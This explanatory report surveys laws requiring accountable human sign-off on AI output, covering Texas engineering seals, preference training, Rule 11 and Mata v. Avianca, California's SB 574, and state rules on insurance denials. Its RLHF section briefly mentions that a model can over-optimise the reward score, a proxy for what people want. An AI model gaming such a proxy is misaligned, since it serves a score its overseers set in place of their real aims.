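# Accountable Human Sign-Off on AI Outputs in Regulated Industries

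## What a credentialed sign-off is and how models learn from preferences

In many regulated fields, a document has no legal effect until a named, qualified person approves it and becomes accountable for it. That recorded approval is a sign-off, and the person who gives it is the signer. Many of the rules requiring sign-offs predate today's AI models, but they now determine what companies may do with the models' output.

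Suppose a firm in Texas uses a language model, a program that generates text and other documents from written instructions, to draft the structural plans for a footbridge. The city cannot accept the plans as they stand, even if they are excellent. Under the Texas Occupations Code's section *Enforcement by Certain Public Officials* (2026), an official who enforces engineering law may accept a plan only if an engineer prepared it, as shown by the engineer's seal.

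People also judge AI models' work much earlier, during training. Developers collect many judgments that one answer is better than another and use these preferences to shape how a model behaves. A field that requires a qualified person to sign off on a model's outputs may or may not have reason to require qualified people for these earlier judgments.

### The five elements of a sign-off

A sign-off combines an identified natural person, a credential, a duty to review, liability for the result, and a record. The Texas engineering rules contain all five.

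A natural person is a human being, not a company. Under the Texas Occupations Code's *Use of Seal*, each licence holder obtains a seal showing their name, so every approval identifies one individual.

The credential is a licence, registration or legally defined qualification that a regulator or professional body grants and can usually withdraw. Under the Texas Occupations Code, an applicant for an engineering licence needs a degree in engineering or a related science, a pass in the examinations, a criminal history check, and four years of practice after a degree the state board has approved or eight after any other. Engineers may not seal documents once their licence has expired or the board has suspended or revoked it.

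In engineering, the duty goes beyond review. Under the Texas Administrative Code's *Section 137.33*, engineers may seal only work that they did themselves or directly supervised, apart from standard specifications that they reviewed and selected. The profession calls this control responsible charge. An engineer who carefully reads a model's finished drawings has reviewed them but may not have supervised the work. The rule does not specify whether instructing and correcting a model counts as supervision.

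Reading alone also cannot catch every error. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two situations leave exactly the same record, a checker who sees only that record cannot be right about both. The paper's example is a bibliography entry with authors, title, journal and year, which reads the same whether or not the cited work exists. Only a literature search can settle the matter, so a signer who has only the document cannot catch this kind of error, however expert the signer is. The paper concludes that whoever signs off needs evidence, time and the power to act.

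Engineers accept liability when they seal work and, in the words of the Texas Administrative Code, "take full professional responsibility for that work". The Texas Attorney General's *RQ-0426-GA* treats the seal as a representation that the engineer endeavoured to meet all the engineering requirements. A building official may rely on that representation, but it doesn't guarantee that the work is perfect. Liability can also exist without any sign-off. A chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly assured a customer that they could travel first and apply for a reduced fare later. The airline argued that the chatbot, not the company, was responsible for the statement, but a tribunal rejected the argument and held the company responsible, as Li and colleagues recount.

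The Texas Department of Transportation's (TxDOT) *Engineer's Seal and Signature Requirements* requires engineers to seal, sign and date the final version of their work before it leaves their control. Under TxDOT's *Signing and Sealing Regulations*, engineers should leave a preliminary document unsealed and, if they release it, mark it as preliminary and identify its author. A model can therefore produce any number of drafts without an engineer having to seal them.

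None of this lets a client see whether the signer could catch a mistake. *The Institutional Window* (2026) opens with a structural engineer who signs off a load calculation that an AI produced. The calculation is excellent, so the client cannot tell from it whether the engineer would notice a bad one. People build that skill by working through cases themselves and lose it when they only approve them. Liability might help. The paper discusses an economic model by Bauer in which more skilled providers fail less often when the AI fails. In the model, a promise to pay for failures therefore costs them less, and a provider's willingness to make it reveals their skill. But the promise has to be enforceable, and a pledge that works in a German software contract may be void in a British one and practically unenforceable in an American one.

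### Four kinds of requirement

Laws that require a human differ a good deal in what they ask of that person.

A reserved decision is one that only people with a given credential may make. For example, under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Persons entitled to issue prescriptions*, only an individual practitioner may issue a prescription for a controlled drug. The practitioner must be authorized to prescribe it where he or she is licensed, and must have a federal registration or an exemption from one. Other people can do much of the surrounding work. An employee may pass the prescription to the pharmacist, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) a secretary or agent may prepare it for signature. The practitioner is still responsible for any defect in the prescription, and the DEA, the federal drug enforcement agency, holds that practitioners cannot delegate the signing.

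A certification is a signed statement that the signer has checked something and that it is true or meets a standard. For example, an accountant may certify a company's financial statements, although other people may have made every decision the statements reflect. The signer adds a personal assertion, and the law can punish the signer for a false one.

A requirement for approval before use binds whoever receives the work. In Texas, officials may not accept engineering plans without an engineer's seal, so a missing seal stops the project even if the plans are sound. Texas combines this rule with other kinds of requirement. Only licence holders may practise engineering, and the seal assures users that the named engineer did or supervised the work.

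General human oversight does not require a credential. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. It is then hard to say who is competent to oversee them. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) argues that the necessary skills vary with the use (overseers in hiring or credit scoring may need training in ethical reasoning) and that companies cannot be sure they comply until someone sets concrete, testable standards. A company could defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. A licence removes part of this problem because an examiner has already tested the person, although the test covered the profession and probably not the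 supervision of AI.

General oversight also leaves open how often to check, whereas a sign-off rule usually specifies when. Li and colleagues calculate how many steps a system can take between checks. If each step is correct with probability at least p, given that all the earlier ones were, then L steps in a row are correct with probability at least p^L. The designer picks a minimum acceptable probability τ, and the most steps allowed between checks is the largest whole number L for which p^L ≥ τ. With illustrative values of p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, L is 13. Li and colleagues would let designers automate the routine checks after validating them and would leave people the authority to set and revise the standard, which demands much less of people than signing every document.

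### Hard requirements and soft expectations

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025), a study of AI and employment, distinguishes human roles that exist by law from those that exist by custom. In the study's 2026 revision, three AI models rated 19,281 job tasks, and one prompt had them identify where humans keep an advantage over AI. One type of advantage is "institutional authority", which has a hard and a soft form. In the hard form, a law or regulation requires a human to be the responsible decision-maker, signatory or fiduciary, as when a physician signs a diagnosis or an engineer stamps structural plans. In the soft form, clients or the public merely expect a human, as when a chief executive presents earnings to shareholders or a teacher leads a class discussion.

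The distinction is useful, but it comes from instructions to a rating model rather than a survey of statutes, and it is imprecise in places. One of its examples of the soft form is an elected official casting a vote, which looks more like a matter of law than of expectation. According to the prompt, institutional advantages can also shift if the law changes. The practical difference between the two forms is that customers may get used to a machine, but a more capable model does not remove a hard requirement.

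A hard requirement can also control far more work than it covers. Dominski and Lee had one of the models break down the tasks. In that breakdown, "decision and judgment", which includes approving a loan and issuing a ruling, takes up about 6 percent of working time, while gathering and processing information take up 38 percent.

### How preference judgments train a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps, starting from a base model that has only learned to continue text. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush and then produced unrelated fragments of web text. So developers first train the base model on examples of questions and good answers until it reliably responds in that form.

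Next, people compare outputs. A person sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Developers gather many such choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will pick. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

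If outputs A and B have equal scores, people are predicted to choose each half the time. If A leads by one point, the predicted chance that people choose it is about 73 percent, and if it leads by two points, about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people actually made.

In the last step, the main model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to look at these answers, so a limited set of judgments influences everything the model later writes. The score is only a proxy for what people want, and a model can over-optimise it, so developers limit how far training can move the model from its starting point. A common shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the main model on the pairs themselves.

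Lambert holds that preference training largely teaches style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, though he rejects the view that it is merely cosmetic. How well it works depends on the people who choose between answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares Lambert's title, treats their choices as noisy observations of a hidden measure of quality, which may differ from person to person. A cardiologist and a layperson who compare two answers about chest pain may well judge them by different standards. Developers seldom report how much their judges disagree. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the major RLHF papers found no agreement statistics in most of their methods sections.

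### AI feedback as a substitute for people

In AI feedback, a model makes the preference judgments instead of a person. The approach goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers wrote a short list of principles and had a model criticise and revise its own answers using them. They then had a model choose the better of two answers based on the principles, and trained on those choices. This produced a relatively harmless assistant without any human labels for harms. Other developers have since simply asked an off-the-shelf model which answer is better.

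Synthetic preference data is attractive mostly because it is cheap. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a human preference sample at about $1.30 and that of a synthetic one, in which models both write and judge the conversation, at one to two cents. They trained three small open models on equal budgets of each. Synthetic data produced high win rates for $200 to $400. On general helpfulness, human data caught up only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. On summarization, it did not catch up at any budget they compared.

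These results are weak evidence about professional work, because the tasks were everyday ones, another model picked the winners, and the $1.30 is what crowdworkers cost. Licensed physicians or engineers would presumably cost far more, which would make the substitution more tempting where the credential matters most. To check the judging model, two authors labelled 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80 percent of the time and with the model 72 and 76 percent of the time. On summarization, they agreed with each other only 60 percent of the time, less often than either agreed with the model.

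Lambert does not think that AI feedback has replaced people or will fully do so. His rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but have little bias, while a model's judgments are consistent but biased, so its errors all go in the same direction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also observes that the preferences in a model trained on AI feedback no longer trace back to a sample of people, only to whatever did the labelling.

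### Whether the credential reaches back to training

The Texas and federal rules above apply when someone signs or releases a document, and they do not mention training. By analogy, they suggest that the judgments that shape a model need not come from credentialed people, even if only a credentialed person may approve its outputs. Under the drug rules, a secretary can prepare a prescription without a medical licence, and Texas engineers may seal work that others did under their direct supervision. The law mostly sets qualifications for the person who answers for the work, rather than for the drafter. A preference judgment also lacks most of the elements of a sign-off, because someone who picks the better of two answers approves no document and does not become answerable for what the model later writes.

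But the same law sets requirements for the signer's training, including the degree and the years of practice. When an engineer reworks a model's drafts line by line, the model's role is like the secretary's. If the engineer approves whatever the model produces, the model is effectively making the decision, so it matters a great deal who taught it what a good answer looks like.

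## Court filings and the lawyer's signature

Courts reject unsigned papers, just as a Texas official must reject engineering plans without a seal. A lawyer's signature certifies what a brief contains, but the court usually examines that certification only after an opponent or a judge has found something wrong.

### What the signature certifies under Rule 11

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is the main rule on lawyers' signatures in civil cases in US federal trial courts. Lawyers signed court papers long before the rule existed, according to *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025). In Thomas More's England, a signature showed only that the party had consulted a lawyer and that the lawyer had examined the document's form. The idea that a lawyer who signs also vouches for the merits of the case apparently emerged in the 1800s.

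Under Rule 11, at least one attorney of record (a lawyer who has formally appeared in the case) must sign every paper in their own name, not the firm's. People without a lawyer sign for themselves, but they cannot sign for anyone else, even with a power of attorney. Companies must appear through a lawyer. When an officer or director of a Wisconsin plumbing company signed its answer to a lawsuit, the court treated the answer as unsigned and gave the company 20 days to file one signed by a lawyer. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless the lawyer or party corrects the omission promptly after learning of it. Rule 11 does not mention AI, but by the same logic a brief signed only with a model's name would count as unsigned.

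Signing now takes very little effort. A filing counts as signed if the lawyer authorizes it through their electronic account and their typed name is in the signature block. Lawyers who challenged the 2020 presidential election result in Michigan argued that a typed name could not expose them to sanctions, and the court called the argument frivolous. Richmond complains that lawyers too often sign by rote.

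By presenting a paper to the court, a lawyer certifies four things:

- The paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
- Its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law.
- Its factual claims have evidence behind them, or the paper identifies them as claims that probably will after further investigation.
- Its denials of the other side's facts are justified by the evidence, or the paper identifies them as reasonably based on belief or a lack of information.

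The lawyer cannot delegate this duty. Richmond quotes the Supreme Court as saying that a signer represents that "he personally has applied his own judgment".

Lawyers certify these things to the best of their knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", but do not guarantee them. The rule does not list the steps of that inquiry. Courts ask what the lawyer knew or should have known when presenting the paper, and they try not to judge with hindsight. The duty continues after filing because a lawyer presents a paper again each time they rely on it.

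A court can sanction a lawyer under Rule 11 at the opponent's request or on its own initiative. If the opponent asks, the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, and the court then judges the lawyer's conduct by an objective standard of reasonableness. If the court acts on its own initiative, the lawyer has no such grace period. Some appeals courts therefore require bad faith before a judge may impose sanctions, while others keep the objective standard. Where bad faith is required, a judge who discovers a fake case without a motion from the other side cannot use Rule 11 to punish mere carelessness.

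A court that finds a violation can decide not to impose a sanction. Any sanction it does impose may go no further than is needed to deter the lawyer and others from doing the same. The court can order a fine, payment of the opponent's legal fees, or a non-monetary penalty such as dismissal of the case.

### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Roberto Mata sued the airline in 2022, claiming he was injured on a flight. The case moved to a federal court where his lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not admitted to practise, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the papers while Schwartz did the work. Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and it made up several court decisions. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that LoDuca had read the filing for style and grammar without looking at any of the cases it cited. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

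Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. When the court ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to produce the decisions, they filed fabricated excerpts. Schwartz had looked for one of the decisions himself and failed to find it, but he did not say so. The lawyers admitted what had happened only in late May, almost three months after the original filing. Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly and ordered them to write to the judges whose names ChatGPT had attached to fake opinions.

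Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, and compared such help with that of junior lawyers and legal databases. Courts in that part of the country must find bad faith before imposing sanctions on their own initiative, as Castel did, so the case does not establish that a careless signature is enough for a penalty. He found bad faith in the lawyers' false statements and their deliberate avoidance of the facts, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had come clean in March or April. He distinguished an earlier case in which a junior lawyer escaped sanctions after relying on a client's signed statement and the firm's files, with no reason to suspect either. LoDuca could have made a similar argument about relying on Schwartz until Avianca's lawyers pointed out the problem.

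### How often invented citations reach the courts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. According to Vaquill (2026), a legal software vendor, the database listed 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. *SB 574* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill for a hearing on 1 July, gave a total of 1,641.

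These figures do not measure how often lawyers' signatures fail. The database includes people who represent themselves and some cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed or that a court dealt with without a decision. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the full number of fake citations and uses of AI in court filings is necessarily larger. There is no count of error-free filings prepared with AI, so the database cannot show whether the error rate is rising or lawyers are just using AI more.

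Specialist legal research tools can still hallucinate. Many retrieve real documents before generating an answer, which should keep them closer to the sources. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found such systems hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. Those tests are old by AI standards, and current models may do much better. But a lower error rate can also make lawyers less watchful, and one who has found the first forty citations sound may only glance at the next ten. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

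Some courts have imposed larger penalties than Castel did. In 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief drafted with ChatGPT. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 21 of the brief's 23 quotations were fabricated. The committee was analysing a bill that became California's response to such cases.

### California's SB 574

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Because legislators amended the bill repeatedly, many published summaries describe rules that are not in the final law. The account below follows the enacted text as reproduced in *SB 574* (2026), a page on the legislation tracker GovBuddy.

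The broadest provision reads in full, "An attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence." The law does not define delegation. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, describes the provision as a ban on fully handing over core legal work, such as drafting briefs. Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (2026) reports the law firm Holland & Knight's view that AI can still help with drafting, research and document review if lawyers remain responsible for the legal judgment. The two readings are compatible, since the law also sets rules for lawyers who use AI "to assist". But neither specifies how much a lawyer must contribute to a brief that a model drafted from start to finish. The Texas rule on supervising engineering work leaves a similar gap.

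Lawyers who use generative AI must also take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct any errors in material they use. This duty covers all their legal work, including letters and contracts that are never filed in court. Holland & Knight suggests that reasonably verifying a citation may mean confirming that the authority exists, is still good law and supports the point.

#### Who must verify citations

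The rule for court filings is stricter. SB 574 adds it to section 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure, California's counterpart to Rule 11. No paper filed in court may contain a citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified". The rule applies to every citation, whether it came from a model, a paralegal, a research service or an old brief.

Two small amendments changed this requirement. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* shows that an earlier version referred to "the" attorney responsible. The final version refers to "an" attorney, so lawyers who share responsibility for a filing can probably divide the citations among themselves. Earlier versions also required the attorney to have "personally read and verified" each citation, but legislators later removed "read and", as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) show. A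 lawyer may now be able to verify a citation without reading the whole decision, although confirming that a case supports an argument still seems to require reading at least the relevant part. The law also leaves open whether a lawyer who runs citation-checking software and looks over the results has personally verified the citations.

Rule 11 has lawyers certify their legal arguments to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, but the new citation rule contains neither qualification. A lawyer in LoDuca's position therefore could not defend himself by saying he trusted a colleague, unless that colleague was also responsible for the filing and had checked the cases.

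Its enforcement is milder. In California, lawyers get 21 days to withdraw or correct a filing even when the court raises the problem, so a lawyer who promptly removes a fake case can avoid sanctions under section 128.7. The State Bar, which licenses California's lawyers, could still discipline the lawyer. SB 574 creates no separate penalties for lawyers. Reed Smith (2026), a law firm that analysed the January version, expected enforcement through court sanctions and State Bar discipline, and the final text does not change that.

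#### Disclosure and confidentiality

Summaries of the bill differ most on disclosure. As the bill stood in January, lawyers would not necessarily have had to disclose their use of AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Misusing AI Targeted by California Senate Bill* (2026). The version that the Assembly committee analysed for its July hearing required lawyers only to consider disclosure when they used AI to create content for the public. The enacted law keeps that provision but also requires lawyers to disclose the use of generative AI to the court for all documents they submit. California Courts' *Use AI?* (2026), a news item, confirms this reading, while Carolino's list of the law's requirements omits disclosure to the court.

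The law does not specify how the disclosure must be written, and it does not exempt minor uses. It defines generative AI as any system that can generate synthetic content resembling its training data, which probably includes the writing assistants in ordinary office software. If most lawyers use such tools, nearly every filing will include a disclosure, and judges will learn little from it.

Judges face a weaker requirement. An earlier version of the bill would have made them disclose any reliance on generative AI in researching or drafting a ruling. Legislators replaced that provision with one directing the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to revisit its existing standard. Under that standard, judges need only consider disclosing AI use in content they provide to the public.

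The confidentiality rule bars lawyers from entering confidential, personal identifying or other nonpublic information into a generative AI system unless access to that information is restricted to the lawyer and people the lawyer has authorized, who must have a duty to keep it confidential. Holland & Knight thinks this may rule out some consumer chatbots. The rule also limits which legal work can become training data.

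#### Arbitrators

SB 574 bars arbitrators, who decide disputes privately outside the courts, from delegating any part of their decision-making to a generative AI tool. If they want to rely on AI-generated information from outside the case record, they must first tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment. The new section includes no penalty for breaking these rules. Legislators dropped a clause that would have made arbitrators assume responsibility for every aspect of an award, whatever tools they used.

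The limits affect an existing service. The American Arbitration Association, a large arbitration provider, offers parties in construction disputes the option of an AI arbitrator trained on more than 1,500 past decisions. Reed Smith concluded from the January version of the bill that California-based arbitrations could not use the service, and the final law kept the ban on delegating any part of the decision. The association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, warning that well-meant safeguards could hold back innovation. Its objection has some weight when both sides knowingly prefer a faster machine decision, because the law does not let them consent to one.

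### Whether existing duties were enough

Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology considers SB 574 largely "duplicative" of ethics rules already in force, according to the law firm Holland & Hart. He has a point, because California's lawyers already had to work competently and diligently, and section 128.7 made them certify their filings. The State Bar issued guidance on generative AI in November 2023, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. In May 2026, Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) asked the State Bar's trustees to publish a new version in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*.

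The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, provides national but advisory guidance. It applies lawyers' ordinary duties, including competence, confidentiality, honesty towards courts and supervision of others, to their use of generative AI. Under the opinion, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers also need a client's informed consent before entering the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from user input, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.

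Senator Tom Umberg, who wrote the bill, replied that the existing duties were not working. He told Reuters that lawyers still "submit materials that have hallucinations" and blame AI, according to Captain Compliance, a compliance vendor. Holland & Hart adds that court rules and ethics opinions vary by judge and jurisdiction and are harder to enforce than a statute.

The patchwork argument is convincing on disclosure, where dozens of courts had adopted their own orders. It is weaker on false citations, because section 128.7 was already a statewide statute with sanctions. Umberg's argument also gives a reason to doubt the new law. If lawyers file fake cases despite the threat of fines and discipline, another duty backed by the same threats may not change much. If the new law helps, it will probably be because its duty is clearer. Lawyers can dispute what "reasonable inquiry" required of a busy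 lawyer, but there is less room to dispute whether someone checked a citation.

The measure was motivated by worker protection as well as concern about errors. The governor's office listed it under "Protecting workers", beside limits on automated firing, and the union SEIU California supported it. The Assembly committee argued that generative AI is unsuited to practising law unsupervised because it tends to hallucinate. Its main example was GPT-4, a model from 2023. The ban on delegation has no exception for more accurate models, so it will remain in force even if the committee's argument becomes outdated.

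### England: Ayinde and Garfield AI

English courts reached a similar position without a new statute. In June 2025 the High Court decided two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. In one, a barrister cited five nonexistent cases in a housing dispute. In the other, a claim for about £89 million against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

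The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, as do lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. It relied on its inherent power to enforce lawyers' duties to the court. The possible consequences are heavier than those under Rule 11, ranging from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. The court decided against contempt proceedings and referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also found that guidance alone was not enough, and called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

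A month earlier, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, had announced that it had authorised Garfield AI, a law firm built around an AI system. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, where hiring a solicitor is often not worth the cost. The system guides clients from the first demand letter to preparation for trial.

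The SRA approved the firm only after examining how it would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system may not propose case law, which the SRA considers a high-risk area for language models. It also needs the client's approval before taking any step. Named solicitors remain accountable for the system's output and for anything that goes wrong.

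Garfield could not easily have produced the filings in *Ayinde*, because its system is not allowed to suggest cases. This restriction guards against fake citations before anything reaches a court, without relying on a lawyer to notice them. It is practical for simple debt claims, which seldom depend on precedent, but would severely limit a system meant for complex litigation. Lawyers at a similar firm in California could accept responsibility for everything the system produced and still break the law, if a court decided that they had delegated the practice of law to it.

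## Health insurance denials and the physician's decision

In health insurance, the need for a qualified person usually depends on whether the insurer is approving or refusing care, whereas California's rules for lawyers apply to every brief, whatever it argues. Many states let software help approve care, and some let it approve care alone, but only a qualified clinician may refuse care on medical grounds. Such a refusal is called an adverse determination, and it is a reserved decision, like prescribing a controlled drug.

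### One request from submission to denial

Insurers use utilization review to decide whether care is medically necessary and therefore whether they will pay for it. They can review care before, during or after treatment. Prior authorization is a requirement to get the insurer's approval before treatment.

Suppose a doctor in California asks a health plan to cover an MRI scan of a patient's spine. The state's main law on AI in these reviews, SB 1120, took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the law firm Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*. Under the text in the State of California's *California SB 1120* (2024), the request goes through these steps:

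1. The doctor submits the request. The plan may ask only for the medical information it reasonably needs.
2. Staff or software compare the request with the plan's written criteria. Any software must take the patient's own history and circumstances into account and cannot rely only on data about groups.
3. If the scan meets the criteria, the plan's staff can approve it without a medical licence. The plan tells the doctor within 24 hours, and the review ends.
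4. If the plan is inclined to refuse, a clinician must act. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, has to consider the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances, and then decide.
5. The plan must reach its decision within five business days of receiving the information, or within 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health.
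6. After a denial, the plan tells the doctor within 24 hours and writes to the patient within two business days. It must give the clinical reasons and explain how to file a grievance. The written notice to the doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

A denial made this way has most of the elements of a sign-off, but liability is weaker. Although the regulator can penalise the plan for each failure, this part of the law sets no penalty for the reviewer.

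SB 1120 is less clear about whether software alone can approve the scan. One sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to clinicians, and an approval could count as such a determination. But that sentence refers back to a rule about denials and modifications, and another provision lets ordinary staff approve requests, so the sentence seems to cover only denials and modifications. The law also forbids software to "delay" care but does not specify whether placing a request in a physician's queue counts as delay.

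### Why the rule covers only denials

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) allows insurers to use algorithms to process and approve prior authorization requests, but requires a human to review any denial based on medical necessity. Holland & Knight's *State AI Health Tracker* (2026) describes a similar rule in Illinois, where an "accredited automated process" can certify that care is necessary but only a licensed professional can find that it is not.

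Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored the Washington law, argued that only physicians should have the power to deny care because "they've taken an oath to do no harm" (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law*, 2026). The law, however, also lets other licensed health professionals deny requests within their scope of practice.

A better argument is that the two kinds of error harm different parties. The insurer pays for a scan that software wrongly approves, so it has a strong reason to fix the software, but when software wrongly denies a scan, the patient pays or goes without. The rule also makes denials slower and more expensive than approvals, which gives insurers a reason to approve cheap or borderline requests. It doesn't protect patients from the harms of unnecessary treatment.

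The American Medical Association, which represents US physicians, has a broader policy that opposes substituting autonomous or semiautonomous AI for physician review in any coverage determination, including approvals. It also wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind an adverse determination, and wants regular audits of the tools, including after significant changes to a model or its training data. Physicians have an interest in the policy because they submit the requests and would also do the reviewing. Taken literally, the policy could slow approvals that patients and their doctors would welcome.

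### What the state laws permit

Seven states passed laws in 2026 on insurers' use of AI. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) concludes that the laws share a few principles, including that a human with clinical credentials has final authority over denials. The laws' wording varies more than that summary suggests.

A law that bars AI from being the sole basis for a denial does not specify who else must take part. An insurer could add a clerk's check of the billing codes and argue that the software was no longer the sole basis. A law that requires a physician to decide may still leave the physician free to follow the software every time. Most of the recent laws therefore combine the two requirements. According to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), AI can do the initial review in Iowa but cannot be the sole basis for a denial,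 and a qualified reviewer or clinical peer (broadly, a clinician comparable to the one who requested the care) must make the decision. Washington and Nebraska also have both requirements.

An earlier draft of the Georgia General Assembly's bill, *S. B. 444*, provided that AI could not be the sole basis of an adverse determination. The final text, *Senate Bill 444*, instead bars AI systems from issuing an adverse determination until a person has conducted a review "in which a clinical peer participates". AI may not supersede the peer's judgment. The text requires only that the peer participate in the review, and it seems to let the AI system issue the denial afterward, although RISE Health describes the requirement as review and approval by a licensed provider.

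#### Texas and California

Texas has the strictest limit on software. Its SB 815, passed in 2025, forbids reviewers from using an automated decision system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". The definition includes algorithms that only suggest or recommend a decision. A physician who reads a model's recommendation to deny, studies the whole file and agrees may therefore put the insurer in breach. The insurer could argue that the physician made the entire decision and the recommendation had no part in it.

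California's ban is weaker than Texas's, despite the similar wording. It bars software from denying care "based, in whole or in part, on medical necessity". That phrase describes the reason for the denial, whereas "wholly or partly" in the Texas law describes the software's part in the decision. A California physician can therefore probably consider a model's recommendation to deny care.

An insurer in Texas could try to comply with SB 815 by having software approve what it can and pass everything else to a physician without comment. But the physician would know that every file they received had failed the automated check, which is a kind of recommendation. The law exempts administrative support and fraud detection, and insurers will probably argue that sorting files is administrative.

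#### Arizona and Alabama

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) regulates the physician's role in insurance denials and does not mention AI, although an earlier version expressly prohibited AI denials, according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives. Since the end of June 2026, an insurer's medical director has had to review each medical necessity denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. State law already required the director to sign denials of prior authorization, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175* (2025). Because the rule covers recommendations from any source, including a model, a nurse or an outside consultant, insurers cannot avoid it by arguing about what counts as AI. Utah will apply a similar standard from January 2027.

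The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026), in force since 1 October, is worded just as firmly. A licensed physician or other health professional must "always" make the decision to deny, delay or modify a request. The professional must be competent to evaluate the AI's recommendation in light of the patient's clinical issues, which comes closer than most laws to requiring skill in supervising AI. But an insurer satisfies these requirements if its representative, relying reasonably on internal policies and outside vendors, attests to them. Fines of up to $5,000 apply only to violations frequent enough to suggest a general business practice, although the state can also suspend or revoke the insurer's authority to operate.

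#### Which clinician

Many states reserved denials to clinicians before they passed any law on AI. Holland & Knight lists Arkansas in 2017 and Kentucky in 2019, among others. The required credential varies a good deal:

| Place | Who must act on a denial | Further qualification |
|---|---|---|
| California | Physician or other licensed health professional | Competence in the clinical issues |
| Texas (SB 815) | Not specified | None |
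| Arizona | Insurer's medical director | Active, unrestricted Arizona medical licence |
| Washington | Physician or other licensed health professional | Must act within scope of practice |
| Georgia (from 2027) | Clinical peer, as a participant | None added by SB 444 |
| Alabama | Physician or other health professional | Competence to evaluate the AI's recommendation |
| Iowa | Qualified reviewer or clinical peer | State specialty and experience requirements |
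| Arkansas | Physician | Current, unrestricted Arkansas licence |
| New York | Clinical peer | Same profession and specialty as the treating provider |
| District of Columbia | Licensed health professional | Same specialty as the physician managing the condition |

A general medical licence does not guarantee relevant knowledge. In Arizona, a medical director who trained as a paediatrician could apparently refuse a cancer drug, while New York would require a reviewer from the requesting doctor's specialty. Washington instead requires denial notices to give the credentials, board certifications and specialty of the provider who oversaw the decision, so patients can at least see a mismatch.

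Illinois has extended regulation further into billing with a law on downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one billed. From 2028, a person must make or review every downcoding decision, according to *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's Payer Issues, 2026). This requirement is closer to general human oversight than to reserving the decision for a physician.

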